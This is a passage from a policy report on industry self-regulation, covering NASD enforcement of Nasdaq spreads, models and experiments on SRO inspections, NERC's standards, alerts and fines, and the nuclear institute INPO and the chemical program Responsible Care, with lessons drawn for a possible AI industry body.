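Dealers also had great influence inside the NASD. Their representatives held most of the seats on the committees that ran Nasdaq and disciplined members, and the staff could not start a disciplinary case without approval from one of these committees. NASD executives treated wide spreads mainly as a commercial problem, because companies might move their shares to the New York Stock Exchange. The NASD also shaped the research it paid for, and one contract with an outside economist let it block publication for $1,000.

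The NASD did try to narrow spreads by rule. Under its excess spread rule, a dealer's spread on a stock could not be more than 125% of the average of the three narrowest spreads. But a dealer who narrowed a spread could then force others to narrow theirs, which gave the other dealers another reason to pressure that dealer not to. The SEC made the NASD agree to fix or repeal the rule.

The NASD could enforce its rules strictly when dealers wanted it to. Dealers disliked a group of smaller firms that traded heavily through Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders, and the NASD subjected some of these firms to special examinations. It was much more lenient with dealers who refused to trade at the prices they had quoted. From 1991 to 1994 it brought only six formal cases of this kind against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, which included most of the largest firms. In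 1995, after it learned the SEC was concerned, it brought 13.

The SEC accepted some responsibility too. A 1963 study had warned of similar behavior among dealers in the same market, including sharing customer information and letting committees set spreads. Yet the SEC also missed the problem, and didn't open its formal inquiry until the fall of 1994, after the academics had published their results.

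### Separating the regulator from the market

In September 1995 a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman recommended that the NASD separate regulation from the business of running Nasdaq. On 10 April 1996 the NASD filed a plan to divide the work between two subsidiaries, and the SEC gave it temporary approval the next day, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval* (1996). By contrast, FINRA's rule on brokers' side jobs spent months under SEC review. Approval can evidently come quickly when both the SRO and the agency that oversees it want it to.

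The SEC censured the NASD and ordered further changes, which the NASD accepted without admitting the findings. People from outside the industry gained a majority on the main board and half the seats on each subsidiary's board. Members lost their veto over new disciplinary cases, and professional hearing officers replaced them in presiding over disciplinary hearings. The NASD also committed $100 million, three quarters of it over the next five years, to better surveillance, more staff and an audit trail following each order from start to finish.

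The SEC also introduced new order-handling rules, which took effect in stages from 20 January 1997. The rules brought dealers' prices on electronic networks such as Instinet into the best prices that Nasdaq showed the public (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb, 2003), so dealers could no longer offer their better prices only to each other and to large investors.

It is harder to know how much the new board helped. The NASD's board had a public majority when its staff mishandled the warnings about Allen Stanford, but doubts about the NASD's authority contributed more to that failure than pressure from members did.

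### Why members gain from weak enforcement

The NASD's behavior makes economic sense if an SRO acts only in its members' interests. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models how often such an SRO would investigate possible fraud.

In the model, an agent such as a broker invests a customer's money. Only the agent can see whether the investment did well, so the agent can report a poor result and keep the difference. The SRO can deter this by inspecting some of the poor results and punishing agents who lied. Customers can also deter it by promising a success fee large enough to make honesty worthwhile. The less often the SRO inspects, the higher the fee has to be.

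Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, chose numbers that make it possible to calculate the fee. A good investment returns 200 and a poor one 20, so a liar who gets away with it keeps 180. A liar who gets caught keeps nothing. Agents dislike risk, so the value they put on money rises with its square root. If the SRO inspects a fraction *p* of poor reports, honesty pays when:

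√fee ≥ (1 − *p*) × √180, or fee ≥ 180 × (1 − *p*)²

With no inspections, the customer has to offer the full 180. The fee falls to about 83 if the SRO inspects 32% of poor reports, and to about 20 if it inspects 67%.

Agents never cheat in this model. They gain from weak enforcement because customers have to pay them more to stay honest. Competition doesn't bring the fee down, because a customer who offered less couldn't trust the agent's report. The SRO inspects rarely, which gives its members some of the benefits of a cartel without any agreement on prices.

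An SRO still inspects sometimes, because customers with good alternatives would otherwise go elsewhere. With these numbers, an SRO left to itself would choose an inspection rate of 32%, while a government agency that acted for customers and did all the inspecting itself would choose 67%.

The SRO becomes stricter if the agency can see what it is doing and add inspections of its own. Whatever inspection rate the SRO chooses, the agency will bring the total up to 67%. But agency inspections cost more, because the agency knows less about the business. Customers pay that cost, so some leave and members lose their fees. The SRO therefore does better if it carries out all the inspections itself. DeMarzo and colleagues say the threat of agency inspections leads the SRO to do just enough to pre-empt the government.

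Low inspection numbers at an agency are therefore hard to interpret. The agency may be neglecting its job, or the threat that it will inspect may be working so well that it doesn't need to. But the threat only pushes the SRO to inspect as much as the agency would. Because inspections cost the agency more, that is less than customers would want from the SRO.

The model partly explains what happened at the NASD. It predicts a response like the jump in cases against dealers once the SEC took an interest. But it treats all members alike, while the NASD favored large dealers over smaller member firms. A strict SRO might also harm customers. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) presents a later model in which SRO investigations can do so by displacing the penalties that a bad reputation would otherwise impose.

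### Testing the threat in a laboratory

Van Koten and Ortmann tested the theory with 168 people in Prague in December 2011. Half played the SRO and half the agency, though the instructions were neutrally worded and did not mention regulators. In each of ten rounds, the computer paired players at random within small groups. The SRO player chose no inspection, a low inspection rate or a high one. The agency player saw that choice and then picked from the same three options. Players earned real money according to a table of payoffs.

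In the main version, the low and high rates were 32% and 67%. The table shows the agency's most profitable reply to each choice and what both players would then earn.

| SRO's choice | Agency's best reply | SRO earns | Agency earns | SRO would earn if the agency never inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | High rate | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Low rate | Low rate | 10 | 9 | 17 |
| High rate | No inspection | 11 | 13 | 11 |

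If the agency never inspected, the SRO would inspect at the low rate and earn 17. But an agency that wants the highest payoff will respond to a low rate by also inspecting at a low rate, which cuts the SRO's earnings to 10. If the SRO doesn't inspect, the agency will inspect at a high rate, and the SRO will earn 8. If the SRO inspects at a high rate, the agency won't inspect, and the SRO will earn 11. An SRO player who anticipates these responses will therefore choose the high rate.

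At first, fewer than half of the pairs typically reached the outcome the theory predicted. By the last few rounds, 50 to 60% did. Random choices would have produced that outcome 11% of the time. Agency players learned quickly, and more than 90% of their choices in the last two rounds were the best available reply. Learning was harder for SRO players because they had to anticipate how the agency would react.

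Van Koten and Ortmann concluded that the results supported the model, which is fair for the main version of the experiment, but the support is weaker than it first appears. They also tested different payoffs, six options and another way of displaying the game, each in a separate version. With the different payoffs, the model predicted that both players would choose the low rate, so a correct prediction there wasn't evidence that the SRO would keep the agency out. Even at the end, 40 to 50% of pairs missed the predicted outcome. The agency players also had no staff shortages and faced no political pressure or lawsuits, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real agency would carry out its threat.

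### An illustration with 100 firms

A simpler example with invented numbers helps show when the threat fails. Suppose an industry has 100 firms and the agency requires inspections of 30% of them each year. Each inspection costs members 1 if the SRO does it and 3 if the agency does. This simplifies the original model, in which customers pay for inspections and members lose when customers leave.

| Situation | SRO inspections | Agency inspections | Cost to members |
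|---|---|---|---|
| SRO meets the requirement | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| SRO does a third and the agency does the rest | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| SRO does none and the agency does them all | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| SRO does none and the agency can't see this | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SRO does none and the agency sees this but can't inspect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As long as the threat works, members prefer to do all 30 inspections themselves, which costs them 30 instead of 90. Each inspection the SRO skips saves them 1 and costs them 3. If the agency notices only some of the missing inspections, the expected cost of skipping one is 3 times the chance that it notices, so skipping saves money once that chance falls below one third. If members also profit from weak enforcement, as dealers did on Nasdaq, the agency has to notice more often.

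An agency that can't check the SRO's work might decide to carry out all 30 inspections itself. Members would then pay 90 whatever the SRO did, and any SRO inspections would add to that. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, found the same result in an extension of the original model. If the SRO can announce strict standards and then quietly apply weaker ones, it leaves all inspections to the agency, even though everyone would be better off if the SRO did them. Laboratory experiments supported this prediction too. The suggested remedy, a fairly light one, is for the agency to check that the SRO does what it announced and punish it if it doesn't.

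### What the threat depends on

Both the Nasdaq case and the model point to two conditions for an SRO to police its members properly. First, outsiders must be able to detect the SRO's failures. Nasdaq dealers displayed their quotes on screens every day, so outsiders could count the missing odd eighths without anyone's permission. Outsiders can rarely check research inside an AI company this way. Second, the evidence must be strong enough to act on. Forbes had described the phone calls nine months before the study made news, but spreads on the best-known stocks did not collapse until newspapers could report a systematic pattern.

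The second condition is that the agency can step in. It needs the legal power to inspect firms and punish the SRO, and enough staff to make the threat believable. The SEC brought four enforcement actions against other SROs between 1980 and 1992, so the NASD had reason to take the SEC's powers seriously. But those powers had little effect on Nasdaq's spreads until outsiders showed the SEC where to look.

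## NERC: how grid reliability rules are written and enforced

For almost forty years, NERC wrote reliability rules for the North American power grid but had no legal power to punish companies that broke them. The power industry created NERC after a blackout on 9 November 1965, when a badly set protective relay disconnected a transmission line near Niagara Falls and the failure spread within minutes across Ontario and the northeastern United States. About 30 million people lost power, some for as long as 13 hours. The federal power regulator asked Congress for authority over reliability in 1967, but Congress did not pass the bill, and the utilities founded NERC as a voluntary council the following year.

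Voluntary rules had a better chance of working on the grid than in most industries. Neighboring utilities share one network, so each has a direct interest in how carefully the others run their part of it. For decades, most were also regional monopolies that did not compete with each other. Wholesale power markets opened to competition in the 1990s, and a utility that spent heavily on reliability could lose business to one that spent less. In the late 1990s, panels convened by NERC and by the Department of Energy both recommended binding rules, and NERC asked Congress for them.

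Congress acted only after a bigger blackout. On 14 August 2003, three high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees within about 40 minutes. The utility, FirstEnergy, had not cut the trees back, and a software fault had silenced the alarms in its control room, so its operators didn't realize what was happening. The regional grid coordinator was also having trouble with its monitoring tools. About 50 million people lost power in eight US states and Ontario. A joint US-Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy and the coordinator had violated several NERC standards, but NERC could not fine them. The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties.

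In August 2005 Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, which told FERC to certify one organization to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC certified NERC on 20 July 2006, according to a later filing by NERC. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted, and they became binding that June. The process took less than two years from the law's passage, largely because NERC had already written most of the rules and companies knew them. That is a good argument for starting an AI body before a statute exists. But NERC also spent years asking for legal power, and a blackout turned out to be the strongest evidence it could offer Congress.

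### From a request to a vote

Anyone can ask NERC for a new standard by submitting a request that explains the risk. The Standards Committee, which the industry elects, decides whether to accept the request and appoints a drafting team, mostly engineers from the affected companies. The team posts a draft for at least 45 days of public comment and holds a vote during the last ten days.

Voters belong to one or more of ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, large and small electricity users, and government bodies. NERC has told FERC that the segments are meant to keep any single company or interest from dominating. According to NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a white paper on reforming the process, a draft passes if at least 75% of the voters signed up for that ballot respond and the weighted vote in favor reaches two thirds.

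To get the weighted vote, NERC works out the share of yes votes in each segment and then averages the segments. It ignores abstentions, and also no votes that come without a comment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three segments vote. Transmission owners vote 80 to 20 in favor, generators vote 70 to 30 against, and large electricity users vote 10 to 0 in favor:

(0.80 + 0.30 + 1.00) / 3 = 0.70

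The draft passes, although only 57% of the individual voters supported it. Ten large users have as much weight as 100 generators. A segment with fewer than ten voters gets a tenth of a full segment's weight for each voter.

This should protect consumers, but the two segments for electricity users rarely have enough voters to use their full weight. Four of the ten segments have never reached full weight, and the number of registered voters fell by 15% between 2017 and 2024. Large utilities have an advantage because a corporate family gets one vote in each segment, as NERC (2026) reminded voters in August. A company that owns power lines, power plants and a retail business can therefore vote in all three segments. Some respondents to a NERC survey complained that such companies can dominate the process.

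If a draft fails, the team revises it and puts it to another vote. Once a draft passes, a short final ballot usually follows, in which voters can only change their earlier votes. Since 2023 the team has been able to skip this final ballot if support has reached 85%. NERC's board then decides whether to adopt the standard and file it with FERC.

The pace varies a great deal, as the ballot histories in NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) make clear. Three standards were on the board's agenda that June:

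| Subject of the standard | Did FERC order it? | Support in first ballot | Support in latest reported ballot | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting sudden losses of solar, wind and battery power | No | 32% | 91% | Project began May 2023 |
| Working out which substations need physical protection | No | 12% | 79%, on the fourth draft | First draft May 2024 |
| Detecting intruders inside control networks | Yes, with a 12-month deadline | 84% | 87% | Project began July 2025 |

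The network standard had an easier path because it extended an existing rule. But the history of the substation standard suggests that an order from FERC also makes NERC act faster. NERC wrote the original standard after gunmen shot at transformers at a California substation in 2013. FERC ordered it in March 2014 with a 90-day deadline, and NERC filed it in 11 weeks. The current revision dates back to December 2022, when FERC asked NERC to evaluate the standard but did not order a new one. The revision took three and a half years to reach the board.

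NERC's members vote on its rules, unlike FINRA's members, who hold seats on the board but do not vote on ordinary rules. Section 215 requires NERC's board to be independent of the companies it regulates, but this does not guarantee that the rules are independent of the industry. If a dozen frontier developers voted on each safeguard under a two-thirds rule, five of them could block it.

### When voters reject what FERC has ordered

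FERC can approve a standard, send it back to NERC, or order NERC to submit one on a particular subject by a deadline. It can't write or amend standards itself, so its backstop authority over rules is weaker than the SEC's. One reason for the restriction is that NERC's standards also apply in Canada, where provincial authorities approve them separately. Once a standard is in force in the United States, FERC can investigate and punish violations without waiting for NERC. Congress set no deadline for FERC to decide on a standard, whereas the SEC has at most 240 days to decide on a FINRA rule.

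On 16 July 2026, FERC used its power to order a standard, telling NERC to file rules for data centers and other large computing facilities by 31 December. NERC had already set itself the same deadline. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) justifies the order as providing more certainty than a voluntary timetable could.

A FERC order binds NERC but not the people who vote on its standards. FERC raised this problem in 2010 and made NERC add a procedure, Section 321 of its rules, for cases in which voters reject a standard that FERC has ordered. NERC's board can call a technical conference, arrange a quick second vote and, as a last resort, adopt and file a standard that the voters have not approved. NERC did not use the procedure for over a decade, but in 2024 the board invoked it twice, for a standard on solar and wind equipment and for the cold-weather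 rules for power plants. A newer provision, Section 322, lets the board start work on a standard without a FERC order.

Henry's *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force* describes how those two disputes persuaded NERC that the process needed more than small changes. Changes made in 2023 had saved only modest amounts of time, and one of them seems to have backfired, because the committee began sending more requests through the slower comment procedure. In February 2025 the board set up a task force, which considered replacing the votes with a notice-and-comment process like the one FERC uses for its own regulations. It also considered a panel of 22 representatives who would vote on everyone's behalf.

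The final recommendations, which the board accepted in February 2026, are less radical. They keep the vote but move it to the end, after the drafting team has worked through the comments. They also merge some segments and abolish the Standards Committee. Mitchell writes in *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* that NERC would also review its priorities twice a year and have faster routes for urgent standards. NERC plans to bring the new rules to its board in spring 2027, and the current voting system stays in place until they take effect.

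NERC can't impose this reform alone, because registered voters must approve changes to the manual that governs how it writes standards, as the American Public Power Association (2025) reminded the board. The founders of an AI body would find it much easier to limit their members' veto at the start than to remove it later.

### Fees, audits and fines

Electricity customers ultimately pay for NERC. Each year FERC reviews the budgets of NERC and the six regional entities that do most of its day-to-day supervision. NERC then divides the cost among the companies that supply electricity to customers, according to how much they supply. These companies have to pay, so a utility can't pressure NERC by withholding its share. Alcoa, an aluminum producer that uses a lot of electricity, challenged this way of dividing the cost and lost in a federal appeals court in 2009. NERC's own budget passed $100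 million in 2023. The regional entities together cost more than NERC, but the combined budget is still far smaller than FINRA's.

At least once every three years, the regional entities audit the companies that operate the grid. They audit other companies according to the risk they pose. They also do spot checks and require companies to certify their own compliance. But regulators learn about most violations from the companies themselves. A company that reports a violation can expect more lenient treatment than one that waits for an auditor to find it, and if the violation is minor, the company may only have to fix it.

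For a serious violation, the regional entity proposes a penalty or negotiates a settlement, and NERC files it with FERC. The penalty takes effect after 30 days unless FERC decides to review it or the company appeals. In 2025 the maximum was about $1.58 million per violation per day. Actual penalties are usually much smaller than this would allow. Two of the largest were $25 million against Florida Power & Light in 2009, over a 2008 blackout, and $10 million in 2019 against a utility with 127 violations of security standards.

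NERC did not name the utility in the second case. Since 2020, FERC and NERC have kept filings about security violations confidential, because a list of a utility's weaknesses would help an attacker. That reason is sound, but the secrecy makes it much harder for outsiders to judge whether NERC is being too lenient, and the Nasdaq case shows how important outside scrutiny was. An AI body would face the same problem with much of what it knew about its members' models and security.

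### Twelve years to a winter rule

Between 1 and 4 February 2011, freezing weather caused 210 generating units in Texas to shut down, lose output or fail to start. Across Texas and the rest of the Southwest, 4.4 million customers lost power at some point. Staff at FERC and NERC investigated and published a report that August. They found that plant owners had not protected equipment properly against the cold, and that many had ignored similar advice after a freeze in 1989.

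NERC responded with a voluntary guideline. Serious work on a binding standard did not start until 2019, after another cold spell nearly caused blackouts in the south-central states. NERC was still working on the standard when a much worse storm hit.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | Cold weather disables 210 generating units in Texas |
| August 2011 | FERC and NERC staff recommend better winter preparation |
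| January 2018 | Cold weather disables or limits 183 units in the south-central states |
| July 2019 | FERC and NERC staff recommend a binding standard |
| February 2021 | A storm disables or limits 1,045 units, and Texas counts 246 deaths |
| June 2021 | NERC files its first cold-weather standards |
| August 2021 | FERC approves them |
| December 2022 | Another storm disables or limits 1,702 units, mostly in the eastern half of the country |
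| April 2023 | The first standards take effect |
| October 2024 | Stricter rules on equipment take effect |
| October 2025 | A revised version with tighter exceptions takes effect |

In the February 2021 storm, more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. Frozen equipment was the largest single cause of the generating failures. In about four fifths of the freezing failures, the temperature was still above the minimum the owners said the unit was designed for. The gas supply also failed, so a good standard for power plants would not have prevented the whole disaster.

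Twelve years and two months passed between the 2011 failures and the first binding rule. Drafting the standards took about two years, and FERC's review took only about ten weeks. Companies then had roughly 19 months to prepare, and the December 2022 storm hit during that period. Most of the delay came before anyone had started to write a standard. The voting system was not solely responsible for that delay, because FERC could have ordered a standard at any time in those years but did not.

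The first rules were also fairly weak. They required plant owners to have a winter plan, train their staff and tell grid operators about the plant's limits, but let owners choose most of the protective measures. The 2024 rules set a temperature for each site, close to the coldest hourly temperatures recorded there since 2000, and required new plants to be able to run at that temperature for 12 hours.

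Owners could still exempt themselves by declaring a technical, commercial or operational constraint. FERC told NERC in February 2023 to define these exceptions more clearly, then approved NERC's revised standard in June 2024 but ordered further changes. When voters did not approve those changes, NERC's board invoked Section 321. The people who would have to pay for winter equipment had helped write the exceptions, and FERC and NERC's independent board had to intervene to narrow them. This is the clearest sign of capture in NERC's record, although some exceptions were reasonable because certain old plants can't operate in extreme cold no matter how much their owners spend.

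Texas moved faster than NERC after the 2021 storm. The state legislature passed a law within four months, and the state's utility commission required plants to complete a first round of winter preparations by 1 December 2021, 16 months before NERC's rules took effect. This suggests that a government can move faster than an SRO after a disaster. But in the ten years before the storm, neither Texas nor NERC had done much in response to the same clear warnings.

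The rules may now be helping. According to the minutes of NERC's board, chief executive Jim Robb congratulated the industry in February 2026 on performing better in a recent cold spell that affected two thirds of the continent. This is weak evidence on its own, because Robb runs the organization that wrote the rules and storms differ too much for a simple comparison.

### Alerts

NERC can also act much faster by issuing an alert, which doesn't require an industry vote. Utility Dive describes these alerts as email-based notices. They have three levels, none of which forces a company to change how it operates.

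| Level | Name | What a company that receives it must do | What it may choose to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advisory | Nothing | Use the information |
| 2 | Recommendation | Confirm receipt and report on its response | Follow the recommendations |
| 3 | Essential action | Confirm receipt and report on its response | Take the essential actions |

Level 2 and Level 3 alerts impose almost the same obligations. The main differences are that a Level 3 alert signals a more serious concern and that NERC's board must approve it. NERC issued the first Level 3 alert in May 2023, on winter preparation, a month after the first cold-weather standards took effect.

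The second concerned inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid. When a fault elsewhere briefly disturbs the voltage, badly configured inverters can cut their output just when the grid needs it. NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry* (2025) reports more than 15,000 MW of losses in major events since 2016, none of which the industry's planning studies had predicted.

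NERC tried weaker alerts first. In March 2023, it issued a Level 2 alert asking owners of solar plants for data, but so few responded that it had to extend the deadline by a month, according to NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance Issues* (2023). Responses to another Level 2 alert in June 2024 showed that many owners did not have up-to-date information about their own equipment, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Level 2 alert*. NERC took nine years to reach its highest level of warning, a Level 3 alert, which it issued on 20 May 2025. Companies had until 27 May to confirm receipt and until 18 August, three months after the alert, to report, according to Certrec's *NERC Level 3 Alert*.

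NERC moved faster on data centers. They have backup power and sensitive equipment, so many disconnect from the grid when the voltage dips. In July 2024, a line fault in northern Virginia made about 1,500 MW of data-center demand disappear within seconds. A sudden loss of demand can be as disruptive as a sudden loss of supply, because generators are then producing more power than anyone is using. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) describes events in which more than 1,000 MW of demand dropped off within seconds, about as fast as supply falls when a large generator disconnects.

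NERC had been studying such events since 2022. It issued a Level 2 alert in September 2025, and the responses showed that most companies had not met its recommendations. The board approved a Level 3 alert on 16 April 2026, and NERC issued it on 4 May. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) sets out seven actions for grid companies, such as building better computer models of data centers, testing new sites before they open and installing devices that record disturbances. It also states that companies will face no penalties for not taking them.

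In one of the requests, NERC asks grid planners to find out what each data center is for, including how its use divides between training AI models and running them. Developers prefer to keep this part of their compute breakdown private. The data would go to grid companies and would not show how much computing power goes to AI research, but the request is a reminder that a regulator can sometimes get useful data from a developer's suppliers.

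On 22 July 2026, data centers in northern Virginia dropped 3.8 gigawatts of demand. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, reports that this was the largest such event in the history of PJM, the region's grid operator. Companies still had until 3 August to report on the alert, and some of the actions would take much longer to complete, so the event alone does not show that the alert failed. A more basic limitation was that NERC did not yet have authority over data centers, so it had sent the alert to companies that run the grid. Those companies could ask a data center to change its settings, but NERC could not order the change.

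The new standard will change this by making large data centers register with NERC. NERC started the project on 16 March 2026 and appointed an advisory group that included companies the standard would cover. Voters had approved the proposals by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC submitted them to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Eight months from project to filing is very quick for NERC. It was helped by a deadline from FERC, a series of recent and measurable incidents, and data from two alerts, none of which it had in the cold-weather case. Many of the voters also stood to gain, because the standard put new duties on other companies' equipment.

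NERC moved quickly partly by requiring less. It originally proposed to cover sites that use at least 20 MW and connect to the grid at 60 kilovolts or more. In August it raised the thresholds (Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026)), and the version that voters approved starts at 50 MW and 100 kilovolts. NERC's June plan also left the hardest requirement, "ride-through", for a later phase. Ride-through means that a data center must stay connected during a brief disturbance, and it is the most direct remedy for what happened in Virginia. The first phase focuses on sharing data, studying new sites and keeping in contact with grid operators.

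Alerts worked best for collecting evidence to support stronger measures. Poor responses to the Level 2 alert gave NERC a reason to issue the Level 3 alert, and NERC plans to use the Level 3 responses when it writes more standards. If NERC had stopped at the alerts, companies could have kept reporting that they had done nothing. An alert system for AI would need a similar route to a binding rule, with a deadline for deciding whether to use it.

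### Why NERC's enforcement staff can't see some of its information

NERC runs the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which collects companies' reports of cyber and physical attacks, combines them with government information and warns other companies. It dates from the late 1990s, when a presidential directive encouraged critical industries to set up such centers.

A company that reports an attack may also reveal that it broke a security standard. If the report could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would probably advise it to disclose as little as possible. NERC therefore prohibits staff at its Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) from telling its enforcement staff about possible violations. It also keeps the center's offices and data separate from theirs, and the E-ISAC has its own chief executive.

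The wall between the E-ISAC and NERC's enforcement staff doesn't give companies immunity. A separate standard requires them to report certain cyberattacks to the E-ISAC and the federal government, and an auditor who discovers a violation independently can still pursue it. The drawback is that E-ISAC staff may know about a dangerous violation that enforcement staff have missed. NERC accepts that risk to get more reports, though it's hard to say how many more, since nobody knows what companies would have disclosed without the wall.

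Frontier developers might also share more about how far AI is speeding up their research if the information could not start a disciplinary case. But while a warning about a cyberattack can help other utilities strengthen their defenses, a warning about one developer's sudden progress may lead its rivals to go faster. A center that collects this kind of evidence would probably need to send some of its warnings only to the supervising agency.

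## Nuclear and chemical self-regulation without delegated legal power

NERC asked Congress for legal power because its voluntary rules were no longer enough, but the US nuclear industry never did. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, its utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which still holds each of them to standards stricter than the law. The chemical industry tried something similar ten years later with a program called Responsible Care, but the results were much worse. Neither is strictly an SRO, since no statute lets it punish anyone. Comparing them helps show what a voluntary arrangement, such as the White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026, needs in place of legal power.

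### How the nuclear institute works

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island concluded that obeying the government's rules was not enough, and that the industry should "set and police its own standards of excellence". According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), INPO issues no regulations and has no legal authority over the utilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses and inspects the plants and fines their owners.

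INPO has 22 members, so it is much closer in size than FINRA to a body for a dozen AI developers. Its budget is about $110 million, mostly from dues. Its board consists of INPO's own chief executive and chief executives from member utilities, and a council of outsiders has only an advisory role. On paper, INPO looks more exposed to capture than the NASD did before its reforms.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. A full review team has 18 to 25 people, including staff on loan from other utilities. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies and examine everything from maintenance to leadership. INPO gives the plant a score from 1 (best) to 5 and explains the results to the utility's chief executive in person. The scores are confidential, but Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president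 showed the chief executives how every plant had done.

Those executives had good reason to care about a competitor's bad score. Most utilities insure against plant damage and the cost of replacement power through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that receives INPO's reports, and a utility's score affects what it pays. Reactor owners also share liability for a large accident at any plant under the Price-Anderson Act. A serious accident could also turn the public against all of them. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reports that Place, an INPO executive, makes this last point to companies entering the industry.

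If a member ignores INPO, INPO's chief executive contacts the member's chief executive and then its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the membership. INPO's own account, which the NRC includes in a national safety report, says that every licensed operator has been a member continuously, so INPO has apparently never suspended one. INPO also makes sure the NRC learns of any violation that a utility fails to report. It has something close to delegated authority in one area, training, where the NRC accepts programs that an independent board accredits through INPO.

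US nuclear plants now run far more reliably than they did in 1979, and INPO reports that worker accident rates are near their lowest ever. It is hard to say how much of this is due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and every operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, was a test of what INPO could do about a member that wouldn't listen. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a January 1988 letter to a committee of the company's directors. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC with a reply.

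In December 1984, INPO's evaluators found that the plant's performance was declining and told the company's top two executives that managers were not enforcing standards. The evaluators returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low". He sent another letter because managers had been defensive, and met Everett privately in April 1986. That October, the plant's score improved to 4.

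The NRC could see many of the same problems. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 over a series of operator errors, according to an NRC account of the case, and in November its chairman met Everett privately. Neither organization had yet discovered the most serious problems. Late that year the company placed six General Electric engineers on the operators' shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to managers about what they saw, and when their complaints had no effect, they went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down. Investigators had confirmed reports of operators sleeping on duty and leaving the control room unattended, according to *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988).

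By then INPO had been pressing the company in private for 27 months. It had correctly identified weak supervision as the problem, but it had not caught the operators sleeping or persuaded the company to change.

The company resisted even while the plant was closed. In its recovery plan that August, it mostly blamed the operators. Pate warned the directors' committee that the real problem was at headquarters, but executives gave the NRC's commissioners the same account on 14 September. The commissioners rejected it, and less than a month later the company announced a reorganization. In late October, Everett asked INPO's team why it was still telling him about problems when the company had just reorganized. The company then let INPO read the interviews from an internal investigation only after INPO insisted. In them, witnesses described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room,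 and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

Pate went over Everett's head in a letter of 11 January 1988. He blamed senior management and called the operators' behavior "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". INPO also asked Everett to send copies to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. By the end of the month, Austin had told the NRC that senior management accepted full responsibility, while maintaining that the letter raised no new substantive issues. Austin and Everett left within months, and the reactors did not restart until 1989.

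The letter probably hastened those departures, but the shutdown did more to make the company change. The closed plant earned nothing, and only the NRC could let it reopen. The NRC's chairman, Zech (1988), said that reopening would require substantial changes at all levels of the company. INPO had been saying much the same since before the shutdown, but the company could ignore it while the plant was running.

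### Responsible Care

In the same month that INPO first warned Philadelphia Electric, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1989 its main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

The program had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what kinds of programs companies should run, but not how much they should cut pollution. In principle, a company could satisfy the pollution code by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A member of the association's board called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored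 the codes, but it never did so in the program's first decade.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the program reduced pollution. The study used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. The data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

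Chemicals differ enormously in how harmful they are, so King and Lenox weighted each one by its toxicity. A pound of the most toxic chemicals counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then estimated how much pollution a facility of a given size and type would normally produce in a given year, and compared this with what it did produce:

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from size and type

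A positive score means a facility is dirtier than similar ones. King and Lenox averaged these scores across each company's facilities, giving larger facilities more weight, and looked at how the average changed from year to year.

Companies in the program polluted more than comparable companies to begin with, which fits the worry that poor performers join to improve their image. They also improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but only non-members improved faster after 1990.

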